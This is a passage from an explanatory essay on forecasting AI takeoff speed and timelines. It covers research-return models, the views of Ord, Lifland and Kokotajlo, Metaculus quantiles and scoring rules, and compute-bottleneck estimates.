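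In the third stage, AI improves itself. To see whether taste alone could make progress accelerate, suppose that the number of chips is fixed and better coding no longer helps. Let S be software quality and T research taste. Then

dS/dt ∝ S^(1−β)·T, with T ∝ S^m, so dS/dt ∝ S^(1+m−β).

Here m is the number of times taste doubles when software quality doubles, and β again measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Progress accelerates if m is greater than β. Each doubling of research speed takes 2^(β/m − 1) times as long as the one before. Lifland's median values are 0.248 for m and 0.315 for β, so each doubling takes about 20% longer than the last. But Lifland is very uncertain about both numbers, and in 38% of his simulations the doublings get shorter.

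In the model's raw output with Lifland's parameters, AI goes from automated coder to superintelligence in under one year in 26% of runs, and in under three years in 43%. Some takeoffs are fast even though m is below β, because the company keeps getting more chips and better coding still helps a little. Lifland and Kokotajlo both adjust the output by judgement, and Kokotajlo's adjusted median for the same interval was about a year and a half. He gave a 9% chance of "things going crazy" by the end of 2026, and a 6% chance that in 2050 there would still be no AI able to do almost everything.

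Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) put the current doubling time of the time horizon at 4 to 4.5 months, down from Lifland's earlier estimate of 5.5 months. The shorter doubling time moves the predicted arrival of the automated coder earlier, and in the model earlier automation tends to go with faster takeoff.

The AI Futures Project's revisions show that a forecast can change a lot with little change in the trend, so getting the date right requires a good model as well as a good trend. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland explains that the AI 2027 scenario had about a year between automated coding and superintelligence. The project's new model gives a slower median takeoff. With median parameters, it also moves a similar coding milestone from January 2027 to December 2031. New parameter estimates account for only about one of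 those five years. Two come from correcting how the old model treated AI's help with research before coding is fully automated, one from lower projections for chips and staff, and one from including the computing power that experiments need.

### Finding the loop too weak

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam also starts from current data but reaches the opposite conclusion. He calculates that the feedback loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. According to Smith, Naam argues that OpenAI's data show AI automating only short pieces of research, that each gain in AI ability adds less speed than the last, and that there is no sign yet of faster AI progress. Naam still expects AI to improve very rapidly by the standards of other technologies. He adds that forecasters have often underestimated AI and that he could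 be the next to do so.

Cunningham and colleagues give a smaller gap. They ask whether AI could make its own progress accelerate without any growth in outside inputs such as staff and training compute. In simplified form, their condition is

r × (percentage rise in research effort when software quality rises by 1%) > 1.

They estimate that software quality and research effort have both tripled each year, so they set r at 1. A doubling of software quality must then at least double research effort. By their figures, that doubling of software quality adds about 4.5 points to the ECI, so each point must raise research effort by about 15%. For instance, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so adopting it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

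The estimate of the actual effect is based on a comparison of Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. It assumes that the older model gave no speed-up and takes the fourfold figure from Anthropic's staff at face value. The result is a speed-up of about 9% per point, which is too weak. The table repeats the calculation with other speed-ups.

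| Speed-up over the 16 points | Rise in research effort per point | How much stronger the loop must become |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 2% | 7 times |
| 2 times | 4% | 3.6 times |
| 4 times | 9% | 1.8 times |
| About 12 times | 15% | At the threshold |

The first two rows use the range from METR's survey of technical workers. A speed-up of 1.3 to 1.6 times would reproduce Naam's gap of five to ten. Even these figures may be too high, because speeding up people's work does not raise research output by the same amount when experiments also need chips.

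Cunningham and colleagues think the loop is getting stronger. The move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. OpenAI also reported that the share of its research computing power devoted to running AI for internal coding grew a hundredfold in six months. An average over 16 points could therefore greatly understate the effect of the latest models. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calculation "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

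### Which inputs divide them

Much of the disagreement is about whether to measure the loop now or after full automation. Forethought's condition, that r exceeds 1, applies once AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues measure a period when people still do much of the research, and a 1% rise in software quality raises research effort by only about 0.56%. Someone could accept both results and conclude that the loop is too weak to sustain itself today but would do so after full automation. Naam's doubts extend to fully automated research, so his argument depends on diminishing returns remaining strong there too.

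Estimates of r vary widely as well. Published estimates of how fast AI software improves range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year, though they don't all measure the same thing. If research effort tripled each year, r would be between 0.4 and 2.1. With r at 2.1 and the fourfold speed-up, Cunningham and colleagues' condition would already hold. But a tenfold improvement doesn't fit the rest of their figures very well. Training compute has grown four- or fivefold a year. Combined with a tenfold software improvement, that would add about 25 points a year to the ECI, compared with the roughly 15 that Epoch measures. A threefold software improvement would bring the total to about 17.

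A limited supply of chips for experiments could change the answer again. Under the earlier square-root formula for labour and computing power, doubling the number of automated researchers while the number of chips stays fixed raises research effort by only about 41%, which effectively reduces an r of 1.2 to 0.6. Forethought and the AI Futures Project think AI could get more out of the same chips, by running experiments that need less computing power or by better judging which ones to run. Attempts to measure how well labour can replace computing power in AI research have been inconclusive.

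AI may also speed up only some parts of research. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent improving an algorithm to a robot picking apples that may reach only the low-hanging ones. Suppose an AI system uses half its computing power on each of two steps, and automated researchers find a way to do one step with almost no computing power. The system becomes nearly twice as efficient, but progress then stalls until someone improves the other step. Cunningham and colleagues expect such spurts. They also think AI may get much better at optimising algorithms without getting much better at less clearly defined work. If so, even a self-sustaining loop might not produce superintelligence soon.

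### How much warning trends could give

Forecasters who trust trends can accept that these inputs are uncertain and still think there would be warning signs before an intelligence explosion. The strongest version of their claim is that the important quantities can be measured and change smoothly enough for people to see an acceleration coming. Epoch's index supports this, since it has risen at a fairly steady rate since 2024 even as companies changed how they train their models.

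Crossing the threshold might not be sudden either. In Forethought's toy example, if r were 1.05, each doubling of software efficiency would take about 97% as long as the one before. Ten doublings later, a doubling would still take about 72% as long as the first, so an observer who measured the pace regularly would have time to notice the acceleration.

The warning could be much shorter if people remain the bottleneck until late in the process. If AI's share of research rose from 90% to 99%, the maximum speed-up would rise from tenfold to a hundredfold. Forecasters could anticipate this by tracking that share, but if they tracked only the ECI, they might not notice until progress had already sped up.

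Outsiders therefore need data that, for the most part, only the companies have. The loop's strength depends partly on how much companies spend on running AI for research, and Cunningham and colleagues found almost no public data on this spending.

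## The case for very broad distributions, and how forecasters handle them

### Ord's argument from disagreement

Forecasters who study the same trends give dates that are decades apart. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord treats the disagreement itself as evidence. In *Broad Timelines*, an essay for Forethought (March 2026), he argues that people should spread their probability over decades instead of choosing between "short timelines" and "long timelines".

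Ord's argument is about when AI will become transformative, not how fast takeoff will be. By transformative he means powerful enough to take over the world if it were misaligned, and already doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. In early 2025 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, thought AI smarter than almost all people at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, gave a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Ord thinks a forecaster who gives a narrow range of dates has to assume that equally informed people are very unlikely to see things more clearly than the forecaster does, although among equals they should do so about half the time.

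Ord also points out that many well-known forecasters already have broad distributions, which people overlook because they quote a single year. Kokotajlo, who is known for short timelines, thinks 2028 is the most likely year for AI that at least matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but he gives only a 27% chance that it will have arrived by then. His median is 2030, and his 80% interval runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord translates this into American presidential terms: 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that, and 24% for later. Ord's own distribution for transformative AI has a similar shape but is wider, with a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years.

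Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project believe most experts haven't thought much about forecasting advanced AI, so it is better to build a forecast than to defer to them. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for machines that can do every occupation. Since occupations are made up of tasks, the 69-year gap probably comes from the wording of the questions. Some of the disagreement among experts may therefore be noise.

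Ord's point about individual forecasters is harder to dismiss, because Kokotajlo built his own forecast and it is still wide. But neither of Ord's arguments shows how wide a distribution should be. Someone could accept both and still prefer Kokotajlo's distribution to Ord's, and the choice between them would matter a lot to a government planning for the next four years.

### Planning across the whole range

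Ord thinks politicians are likely to misuse a broad forecast, either by picking whichever date within it suits them or by waiting until the uncertainty goes away. He compares the first mistake to that of a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. Waiting fails because the uncertainty will probably last until transformative AI is almost here, when it will be too late for most responses.

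Ord advises preparing for early arrival while also starting projects that take years to produce results, such as founding a research field or training students. He gives about a one-in-five chance that transformative AI arrives within five years, so a book that needs five years to have an effect keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. He warns against tailoring plans too closely to today's world, since by 2035 different companies may lead the field and China may have invaded Taiwan, which makes most of the West's advanced chips. He thinks governments do too little to prepare for early arrival, and that people who already work on AI risk may do too little to prepare for later arrival.

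A reply under the essay accepts the broad distribution but argues that most people should still focus on the near term. Its writer gives about a 25% chance that AI fully automates AI research within two and a half years, and 50% within five. The writer argues that near-term work has more leverage because fewer people are doing it, planning is easier for a world that has changed less, and early arrival is more dangerous. Such work would also still be fairly useful if AI came late, while long-term projects would be less useful if it came early.

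The two sides can be compared with a simple calculation. Let p be the chance of early arrival. Let k be how much more good near-term work does if AI comes early than long-term work does if AI comes late. If each kind of work is useless in the other case, near-term work is better when

p × k > 1 − p, and therefore k > (1 − p)/p.

With Ord's one-in-five chance, k has to be above 4. If near-term work kept half the value of long-term work when AI came late, k would only have to be above 2. With a 50% chance of early arrival, k only has to be above 1, even if near-term work has no value when AI comes late. The two probabilities are for different milestones, since AI could automate AI research well before it transforms the world. But the calculation shows that two people with broad distributions can reasonably make opposite plans, and that a better estimate of k might do more to settle which plan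 to follow than a better forecast would.

### Quantiles on a logarithmic scale

Forecasters can state a distribution that runs from days to decades by giving quantiles, such as the date by which they think there is a 25% chance that the event has happened. They can then place the quantiles on a logarithmic scale, where every tenfold increase in time takes up the same length.

Metaculus uses this method for a question about takeoff speed. *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (2021) covers the time from the first weakly general AI, a single system that passes a set list of tests, to the first superintelligence. The scale runs from one day to 600 months. In 2026, the combined median of 357 forecasters was 28.1 months, and the middle half of their distribution ran from 8.45 to 117 months.

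| Quantile | Months | Position on an ordinary scale | Position on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower quartile | 8.45 | 1% | 57% |
| Median | 28.1 | 5% | 69% |
| Upper quartile | 117 | 20% | 83% |

On a linear scale, every takeoff shorter than a year would fall in the first 2%, where a forecaster could hardly distinguish a week from six months. The logarithmic scale leaves enough room for both short and long takeoffs.

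The question also has an open upper bound, so forecasters can give some probability to takeoffs longer than 600 months without saying how much longer. Metaculus recommends open bounds whenever there is even a small chance that the answer falls outside the range. In July 2025, forecasters put 12.1% of their probability above 600 months. The mean therefore can't be calculated, but the published quantiles show that it was at least about 98 months, while the median was 30. *Metaculus and medians* describes a similar gap in a forecast of monkeypox deaths, where the median was 541 and the mean about 2,316. A few careless or joking forecasters can inflate a mean, which is a good reason to publish the median, but anyone who used the median to budget for the average case would plan for far too little.

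The difference between two median dates can also be far from the median time between the two events. *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?* subtracted the platform's median date for weak AI from its median date for strong AI and got about 57 months, but the median answer to a direct question about the gap was 25.8 months. Different people may have answered the questions, but even one consistent forecaster could give such answers. Suppose a forecaster considers three futures equally likely, in which weak AI arrives after 1, 2 or 10 years and strong AI follows 1, 9 or 2 years later, respectively. The median dates are 2 and 11 years away, a difference of 9 years, but the median gap is only 2 years.

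Recording uncertainty in this way doesn't reduce it. The median on the Metaculus question written by casens was 42.2 months in November 2024. It has since fallen by a third, but the distribution hasn't narrowed. The upper quartile was about 12 times the lower quartile in November 2024 and about 14 times in 2026.

A better scale also doesn't help when nobody can tell what would count as an answer. In its *Question writing and submission guidelines*, Metaculus advises question writers to imagine asking a clairvoyant and to check whether even the clairvoyant could give a definite answer. One of its examples that doesn't clearly pass this test is whether an AI will exhibit a goal that its human creators didn't supply. Forecasts of how an intelligence explosion turns out depend heavily on questions like this.

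### Scoring narrow and broad forecasts

Forecasters often compare broad and narrow forecasts after the event using the logarithmic score, which Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* defines as the natural logarithm of the probability given to the outcome that occurred. A probability of 100% for that outcome scores 0, and any lower probability scores below 0. Forecasters can't improve their expected score by stating a probability they don't believe.

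Suppose three forecasters divide the possible lengths of takeoff into four ranges: under one year, one to three years, three to ten years, and more than ten years or never.

| Forecaster | Chance given to 1–3 years | Chance given to each other range | Score if takeoff lasts 1–3 years | Score otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 25% | 25% | −1.39 | −1.39 |
| Narrow | 94% | 2% | −0.06 | −3.91 |
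| Very narrow | 99.7% | 0.1% | −0.003 | −6.91 |

A very narrow forecast scores almost no better than a narrow one when it is right, and 3 points worse when it is wrong. But the narrow forecaster has a better expected score than the broad one if the true chance of a one-to-three-year takeoff is above 66%, even though 94% would then be too confident. The very narrow forecaster needs a true chance above 80% to beat the broad one. Someone who spreads probability evenly to avoid embarrassment will therefore score worse than anyone with good information.

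The logarithmic score also gives no credit for near misses, as *Scoring Rules* explains with forecasts of a football match. The narrow forecaster scores −3.91 whether takeoff lasts four years or forty. Other methods, such as the ranked probability score, take distance into account. The ranked probability score compares the forecast with the outcome at each boundary between ranges, and lower scores are better. The narrow forecaster would get 0.92 for a four-year takeoff and 1.88 for a forty-year one.

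Metaculus counts anything beyond an open bound as a single outcome. A forecaster who put 12.1% above 600 months (50 years) would get the same logarithmic score, −2.11, for a takeoff of 51 years as for one of 500. The scores therefore give forecasters no reason to think about what lies beyond the bound.

With only one takeoff to score, luck is also hard to rule out. If the takeoff lasted two years, the forecaster with the very narrow distribution would outscore the one with the broad distribution, whether through skill or luck. The Metaculus question isn't due to resolve until 2200, so most of its forecasters may never learn their scores.

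### Sampling over uncertain inputs

When a forecast depends on several uncertain quantities, combining the best estimate of each can give a badly misleading answer, even if every estimate is reasonable.

Sandberg, Drexler and Ord showed this in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), a paper on why we see no sign of other civilizations in a galaxy with so many stars. In their example, a civilization arises around a star only if nine conditions all hold, and the probability of each condition is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.2. Taking 0.1 for each gives every star a one in a billion chance of a civilization. A galaxy of a hundred billion stars would then have about 100 civilizations on average, and practically no chance of being empty.

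The researchers then drew a random value for each of the nine probabilities, calculated the result, and repeated this many times. The average was still 100 civilizations, but the chance of an empty galaxy was about 21%. In some runs, several probabilities were very small, which made civilizations extremely rare. Other runs had huge numbers of civilizations, which kept the average high. When the researchers used the far wider ranges found in the scientific literature, they got at least a 53% chance that humanity is alone in the galaxy, which makes the lack of visible alien civilizations much less surprising.

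In 2020 Ajeya Cotra applied similar reasoning to AI in a report on "biological anchors". She estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI, defined as AI with at least as large an impact as the industrial revolution. Her comparisons ranged from the computation a human brain does while growing up, about 10²⁴ operations, to all the computation nervous systems did over evolution, about 10⁴¹. She gave each comparison some weight instead of choosing one, and combined them with projections of computing costs, spending and better algorithms. Her median date was 2050. The AI Futures Project thinks trends in test scores are now better evidence than comparisons with the brain, but it still spreads probability over uncertain inputs.

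A forecast based only on median inputs can miss an intelligence explosion, because the AI Futures Model can behave very differently on either side of a threshold. When better research taste is the only source of progress, progress slows down under Lifland's median inputs. But it speeds up in 38% of his simulations, and in 17% each doubling takes at most 70% as long as the one before.

Sampling can go wrong if the inputs depend on each other. If a very fast takeoff requires each of two inputs to be in its top tenth, the chance is 1% when they are independent and 10% when they always rise together. The AI Futures Project assumes that AI that learns coding quickly also tends to acquire research taste quickly. Among simulations in which AI codes as well as the best humans, and far faster, by 2027, the 17% therefore rises to 35%. More simulations can't settle whether early arrival goes with fast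 takeoff, and Kokotajlo isn't sure it does. If AI took longer to automate research, companies would have built up far more chips by then, and takeoff could be extremely fast.

### Allowing for a wrong model

Lifland therefore adjusts his model's results by judgement. The model's median for the automated coder was late 2030, and he moved it to mid-2032. He moved the 90th percentile much further, from 2062 to 2085. His main reasons were that the model might contain mistakes he hadn't found, and that it might underestimate how hard it will be to get enough training data.

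He had put his own median for AI that can outperform the best human coders at 2030 because he distrusted the project's earlier model, which gave December 2028. He now thinks 2030 looks closer to the truth. He made a smaller adjustment this time because the team had tested the new model more thoroughly.

Lifland adjusted takeoff in the other direction. He raised the chance of going from automated coder to superintelligence in under three years from 43% to 60%, and in under one year from 26% to 30%. The model leaves out AI that designs and makes better chips, and it doesn't let companies switch to research that needs fewer experiments. He thinks unknown mistakes alone would point to a slower takeoff, but that these omissions matter more.

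The size of the adjustment shows how much he relies on things outside the model. Suppose someone trusts the model with probability 1 − w and otherwise relies on another view of takeoff. Then

P(under three years) = (1 − w) × 0.43 + w × P(under three years, on the other view).

A result of 60% requires w to be at least 0.3, even if a takeoff of under three years is certain under the other view. If the probability under that view is 77%, w has to be about 0.5. Lifland didn't make the calculation this way, but his final number is hard to explain unless he gave a lot of weight to considerations the model leaves out.

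Kokotajlo widened his distribution for the date in both directions and kept the same median. He trusts the model less on takeoff than on dates, and thinks disagreements about how to model takeoff matter more at this stage than better values for the model's inputs. The project also suggests a rough rule that a trend will continue for about as long as it has already lasted. METR's data start in 2019, so by this rule the trend is a reasonable guide until the early 2030s. But most of the disagreement between Kokotajlo and Ord concerns later years.

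Forecasters have no accepted way to decide how much to widen a forecast. A forecaster who dislikes a model's result can find reasons to move back towards the date they already had in mind, and the final probability won't show whether they did. Publishing the model's result beside the adjusted one, as Lifland does, at least lets other people judge the reasons for each change.

### Conditional forecasts

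Forecasters can also reduce confusion by stating their assumptions. The Forecasting Research Institute runs LEAP, a panel of AI scientists, economists, other experts and superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records). LEAP's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* covers an April and May 2026 survey that included a question about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the institute defined as AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

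The median expert gave a year of 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047, but only on the assumption that AGI arrives before 2100. The panel's median chance that it will, to the satisfaction of most panelists, was 80%. Treating the experts' answers as one forecast gives

P(AGI by 2050) = 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%.

The panel's date for a 50% chance of AGI is therefore later than 2050. It falls where the conditional distribution reaches 62.5%, because the panel gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving this century, and 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. This is approximate, since the median answers to the two questions may come from different people. A newspaper report that "experts expect AGI in 2050" would leave out the 20% chance the panel gave to AGI not arriving this century.

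Conditional forecasts can also connect the date of AI with its outcome. In October 2025, forecasters on another Metaculus question put the existential risk from AGI at 40% if it arrives between 2025 and 2029, and at 29% if it arrives in the 2030s. The lower risk might come from whatever causes the delay rather than from the delay itself. For example, AGI might arrive later because governments have become more careful, in which case the same delay caused by a shortage of chips might not make it any safer.

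### Questions that resolve late or never

Metaculus forecasters give only a 1% chance that humans will be extinct five years after AGI. This doesn't necessarily contradict the figures of 29% and 40% for existential risk, which includes disasters that leave survivors and isn't limited to five years. But a low forecast on the extinction question is also a safe way to earn points, because nobody would be alive to receive points for correctly predicting extinction.

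Conditional trees deal with the delay by linking a distant question to events that people can check sooner. Forecasters look for an early event that would change their view of the distant question, and estimate the probability of the distant outcome with and without that event. They can then add further branches.

In Lifland's simulations, for example, the chance that each doubling takes at most 70% as long as the one before is 17% overall, but 35% if AI outperforms the best human coders by 2027. Suppose that early event has a 10% chance. The probability without it is then (0.17 − 0.1 × 0.35)/0.9 = 15%. Observers will know by the start of 2028 whether it has happened. If it has, they should roughly double their estimate, but if it hasn't, they should lower it only slightly. A good tree needs early events that could go either way and would change the forecast a lot in at least one case.

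Waiting until 2028 would test the forecast of the early event, but not the 35% or the 15%. Those depend on how the forecaster thinks coding ability relates to takeoff, and one result isn't enough to check that. A tree can therefore show people when to change their minds, but not whether they did so by the right amount.

Reciprocal scoring, which Karger, Monrad, Mellers and Tetlock proposed in 2021, can reward forecasters without anyone knowing whether the distant event happens. Forecasters predict the median answer of another group of skilled forecasters, with whom they can't communicate, and are rewarded for getting close. If each group expects the other to try to answer accurately, its best strategy is to do the same. The 2022 tournament on extinction risk used this method for its long-range questions.

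Reciprocal scoring works less well if forecasters expect the other group to be wrong. In that tournament, an AI expert who privately put the risk of extinction from AI at 10%, but expected the superforecasters to say about 0.4%, would have earned more by answering 0.4%. The method encourages careful thought and gives results within months, but it can't reveal a mistake that both groups share.

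## How much of the uncertainty about speed better data could remove

Forecasts of takeoff speed span a wide range partly because nobody has measured the important quantities well. The returns to research, r, matter most, because a small change in r can move the date by years.

### What an error in r does to the speed

Chan and colleagues take their values of r from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who in 2025 compared progress with the number of researchers in three fields of AI. The central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% ranges are roughly 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2. Only the last range, for language models, is entirely above 1.

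Chan and colleagues estimate a speed by averaging the three fields, which gives λ = 1.40, β = 1.01 and e = 0.39. Each doubling of software quality then takes about 76% (2^(−0.39)) as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times faster after about 17 months, so a year of progress at today's pace then takes five weeks.

The same calculation works for other values of r. Once the pace has risen tenfold, a doubling takes a tenth as long as the first one did, so the doublings up to that point add up to

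4.5 × (1 − 0.1)/(1 − 2^(−e)) months.

The table keeps β at 1.01 and changes only r.

| r | e | Months until progress is ten times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 1.07 | 0.07 | 85 |
| 1.2 | 0.20 | 31 |
| 1.39 | 0.39 | 17 |
| 1.9 | 0.91 | 9 |

Errors in r matter most when r is close to 1. Raising r from 1.07 to 1.2 brings the tenfold speed-up forward by four and a half years, while raising it from 1.39 to 1.9 brings it forward by only about eight months.

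Chan and colleagues give several reasons to distrust the estimates, one of which is that researchers disagree about what software quality should measure. Software that takes less computing power to run lets a company run more automated researchers, while software that takes less to train gives it a better model, and nobody knows how many ordinary researchers a better model is worth. The existing estimates of r use training efficiency, although running efficiency has the clearer link to the size of the workforce.

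The estimates also come from years when companies were buying far more chips. Some software ideas help mainly at large scale, including the transformer, the design behind today's language models. An estimate that attributes the whole gain to software will be too high for a period when the number of chips is fixed.

Other errors could make the estimate of r too low. Most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, such as teaching it to use tools. And if no number of mediocre researchers can replace a brilliant one, better models add more to research than the estimates assume.

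Better records could remove some of the uncertainty about speed. Ho and Whitfill had to count the names on published papers because they had no direct figures for research staff, which companies could supply. No records can show whether the equation still holds at the growth rates of an intelligence explosion, since economists have only checked it at growth rates of a few percent a year.

### Two returns instead of one

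Tadepalli splits r into two quantities. Capability is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much research AI does per unit of computing power on those tasks.

The model treats tasks as complements, so research needs all of them, and a surplus of one only partly makes up for a shortage of another. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its tasks almost at once, but research is still limited by how fast people do the rest. If only capability improves, the same chips are spread over more tasks, and the automated workforce doesn't grow. A software intelligence explosion therefore requires the returns on both to exceed 1, and the lower of the two eventually determines its speed.

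The efficiency return is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research staff. Tadepalli estimates these rates at 0.92 and 0.86 a year on a logarithmic scale, a ratio of 1.07. At that ratio, each doubling of cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient. Progress accelerates only if each doubling makes AI more than twice as efficient.

Measuring capability is harder, because nobody has a full list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon and assumes that AI can do every task up to a certain length and none beyond it. The formula is

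capability return = (k × s × g_h)/((1 − σ) × g_R).

Here g_h is the growth rate of the time horizon, s is the part of that growth due to software, and g_R is again the growth rate of research staff. σ measures how easily one research task can substitute for another, and k measures how quickly the amount of work falls off as tasks get longer. At the central k value of 1.31, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work still done by people. The capability return is 3.45, far above the level needed for an explosion.

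Tadepalli drew 200,000 sets of values for the six inputs from the ranges below and calculated how much of the uncertainty about an explosion would disappear if someone learned the exact value of one input.

| Input | Central value | Range | Uncertainty resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in efficiency per year | 2.5-fold | 1.5- to 7.5-fold | 45% |
| Growth in research staff per year | 2.4-fold | 1.9- to 3.2-fold | 11% |
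| Fall-off in work at longer task lengths (k) | 1.31 | 0.52 to 1.87 | 2% |
| Ease of substituting tasks (σ) | 0.61 | 0 to 0.83 | 2% |
| Software's share of time-horizon growth (s) | 46% | 31% to 71% | 1% |
| Growth in the time horizon per year | 6.9-fold | 4.8- to 10.6-fold | under 1% |

The efficiency return exceeded 1 in 56% of the draws, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. The capability return exceeded 1 in 85%, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22. Both exceeded 1 in 49%. A low efficiency return alone prevented an explosion in 37% of the draws, a low capability return alone did so in 7%, and both were too low in the remaining 7%.

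The median capability return in the simulation is 2.01, below the central estimate of 3.45, because the ranges for k and σ extend much further below their central values than above them. The value of k is based on only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours, none of them longer than 18.5 hours. With k at the bottom of its range and everything else unchanged, the capability return would still be about 1.4. If σ were also at the bottom of its range, the return would fall to about 0.5.

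Tadepalli warns against reading 49% as the probability of an explosion. The figure is the share of draws from ranges chosen to cover the published evidence, and different ranges would give a different share.

The 45% is a share of the variance of a yes-or-no answer, which is p × (1 − p), or 0.25 when p is 49%. Removing 45% of that leaves about 0.14 on average, the same as for a forecast of 16% or 84%. Learning the growth of efficiency would therefore turn something close to a coin toss into a fairly confident forecast, at least within the model. An explosion occurred in none of the draws with the slowest fifth of efficiency growth and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth. Learning all five other inputs together would remove only 24% of the variance. Removing the last 31% requires knowing both efficiency growth and the other inputs.

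These percentages are about whether an explosion happens, not how fast it goes. Efficiency should also matter a lot for speed, because it gave the lower of the two returns in 80% of the draws, but Tadepalli doesn't calculate how much of the uncertainty about speed efficiency accounts for.

### Why estimates of efficiency disagree

Tadepalli combines four estimates of how fast efficiency improves, three of which are close together. The computing power needed to reach a given score on a test of graduate-level science has fallen about 3.2-fold a year, judging by the prices of openly available models. The computing power needed to train a model to a given standard has halved every 8.4 months for language and every 9 months for image recognition.

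The fourth estimate is only about 9% a year. Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older AI designs with and without particular innovations, and could account for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Innovations whose benefit depends on scale contributed a factor of 2,700. Everything else contributed a factor of 2.6 over the eleven years, which works out to the 9% a year.

Dividing each estimate by the growth in research staff gives an efficiency return of about 1.4 for the science-test estimate and 0.1 for the one from Gundlach and colleagues. This gap quantifies the worry about growing computing power. Measuring either estimate more precisely wouldn't settle it, because forecasters need to know how much new software would improve efficiency if a company stopped adding chips. The 9% figure is probably too pessimistic for this, since a company with a huge fixed stock of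 chips could still discover methods that improve efficiency at that scale.

The science-test estimate also has weaknesses: it covers only a few open models between April 2024 and November 2025, and Tadepalli divides it by staff growth measured mostly since late 2022. AI companies could produce a much better estimate by recording how much computing power each successive model needs to reach the same score on the same tasks.

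Even perfect figures for all six inputs would leave some uncertainty about speed, because the model omits experiments' need for computing power, which could slow progress or stop it from accelerating. It also treats superhuman research taste only as greater efficiency at one task, whereas taste is a main cause of fast takeoff in the AI Futures Model. Finally, the model never reaches full automation, because people always keep some of the tasks.

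### Whether a shortage of chips would stop it

The effect of a shortage of chips for experiments depends on the elasticity of substitution between computing power and research labour, which measures how easily one can replace the other. If the elasticity is 2 and wages rise 1% relative to the price of computing power, companies use about 2% more computing power per researcher. The three formulas compared earlier for the pace of progress have elasticities of zero (the smaller of labour and computing power), one (the square root of their product) and infinity (their average).

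In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) work out what an explosion requires when AI can fully replace human researchers but the stock of chips is fixed.

| Elasticity | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | r is above 1 |
| Exactly 1 | r times labour's weight in research is above 1 |
| Below 1 | Ideas get easier to find as software improves |

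They consider the last condition fairly implausible, because then even a human research staff that never grew would eventually cause an explosion.

If the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power is below 1, a fixed supply of computing power puts a ceiling on research effort, but the ceiling may be high. Suppose the two start out equal, with equal weight, and labour grows a thousandfold while computing power stays fixed. With an elasticity of 0.5, research effort almost doubles, with a ceiling of twofold. With 0.8 it grows about eightfold, with a ceiling of sixteenfold, and with 2 it grows 266-fold. A shortage of chips could therefore prevent an explosion in the mathematical sense and still allow a burst of progress that governments would find very hard to handle.

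Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate the elasticity from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to staff, and the companies used far more of it per employee. Their estimate was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which suggests that labour and computing power are good substitutes.

They then tried a version in which researchers need experiments close to the size of the company's largest models. Those models grew so quickly that such an experiment became more expensive relative to staff, even though each calculation became cheaper. Companies nevertheless spent a growing share of their research money on experiments, as they would if staff couldn't replace them. The estimated elasticity was −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The true elasticity can't be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable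 from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

So whether the data rule out an explosion depends on whether progress needs experiments at close to full scale. Better algorithms alone would not remove this bottleneck, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and for the largest training runs in the same proportion. To remove it, automated researchers would have to keep getting better at predicting the results of large training runs from small ones. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate from very small experiments in some cases, but that small experiments may reveal little about what works at the largest scales.

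The data are also poor. Whitfill and Wu had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They couldn't observe research computing power, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing power, based on a news report about OpenAI's 2024 spending. They warn that the frontier-experiment estimate could be badly wrong as a result.

The companies know how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI researchers, and Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring them to report it. Those figures would replace the study's weakest assumption. They wouldn't show what happens with a thousand times as much labour, but a company could learn something about that by giving similar teams of AI agents different amounts of computing power and comparing their results.

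Until someone does this, the bottleneck adds a lot of uncertainty that the 49% doesn't include. A forecaster who treated 49% as a probability, and saw an even chance that experiments are a hard limit, would have to cut it to about 25%.

### What chance adds

Even if researchers settled all these questions and knew r exactly, discoveries would still arrive at unpredictable times. Li and colleagues calculate how much this matters when e is 0.39, each discovery improves software by 10%, and software quality initially grows at a rate that would double it every 4.5 months.

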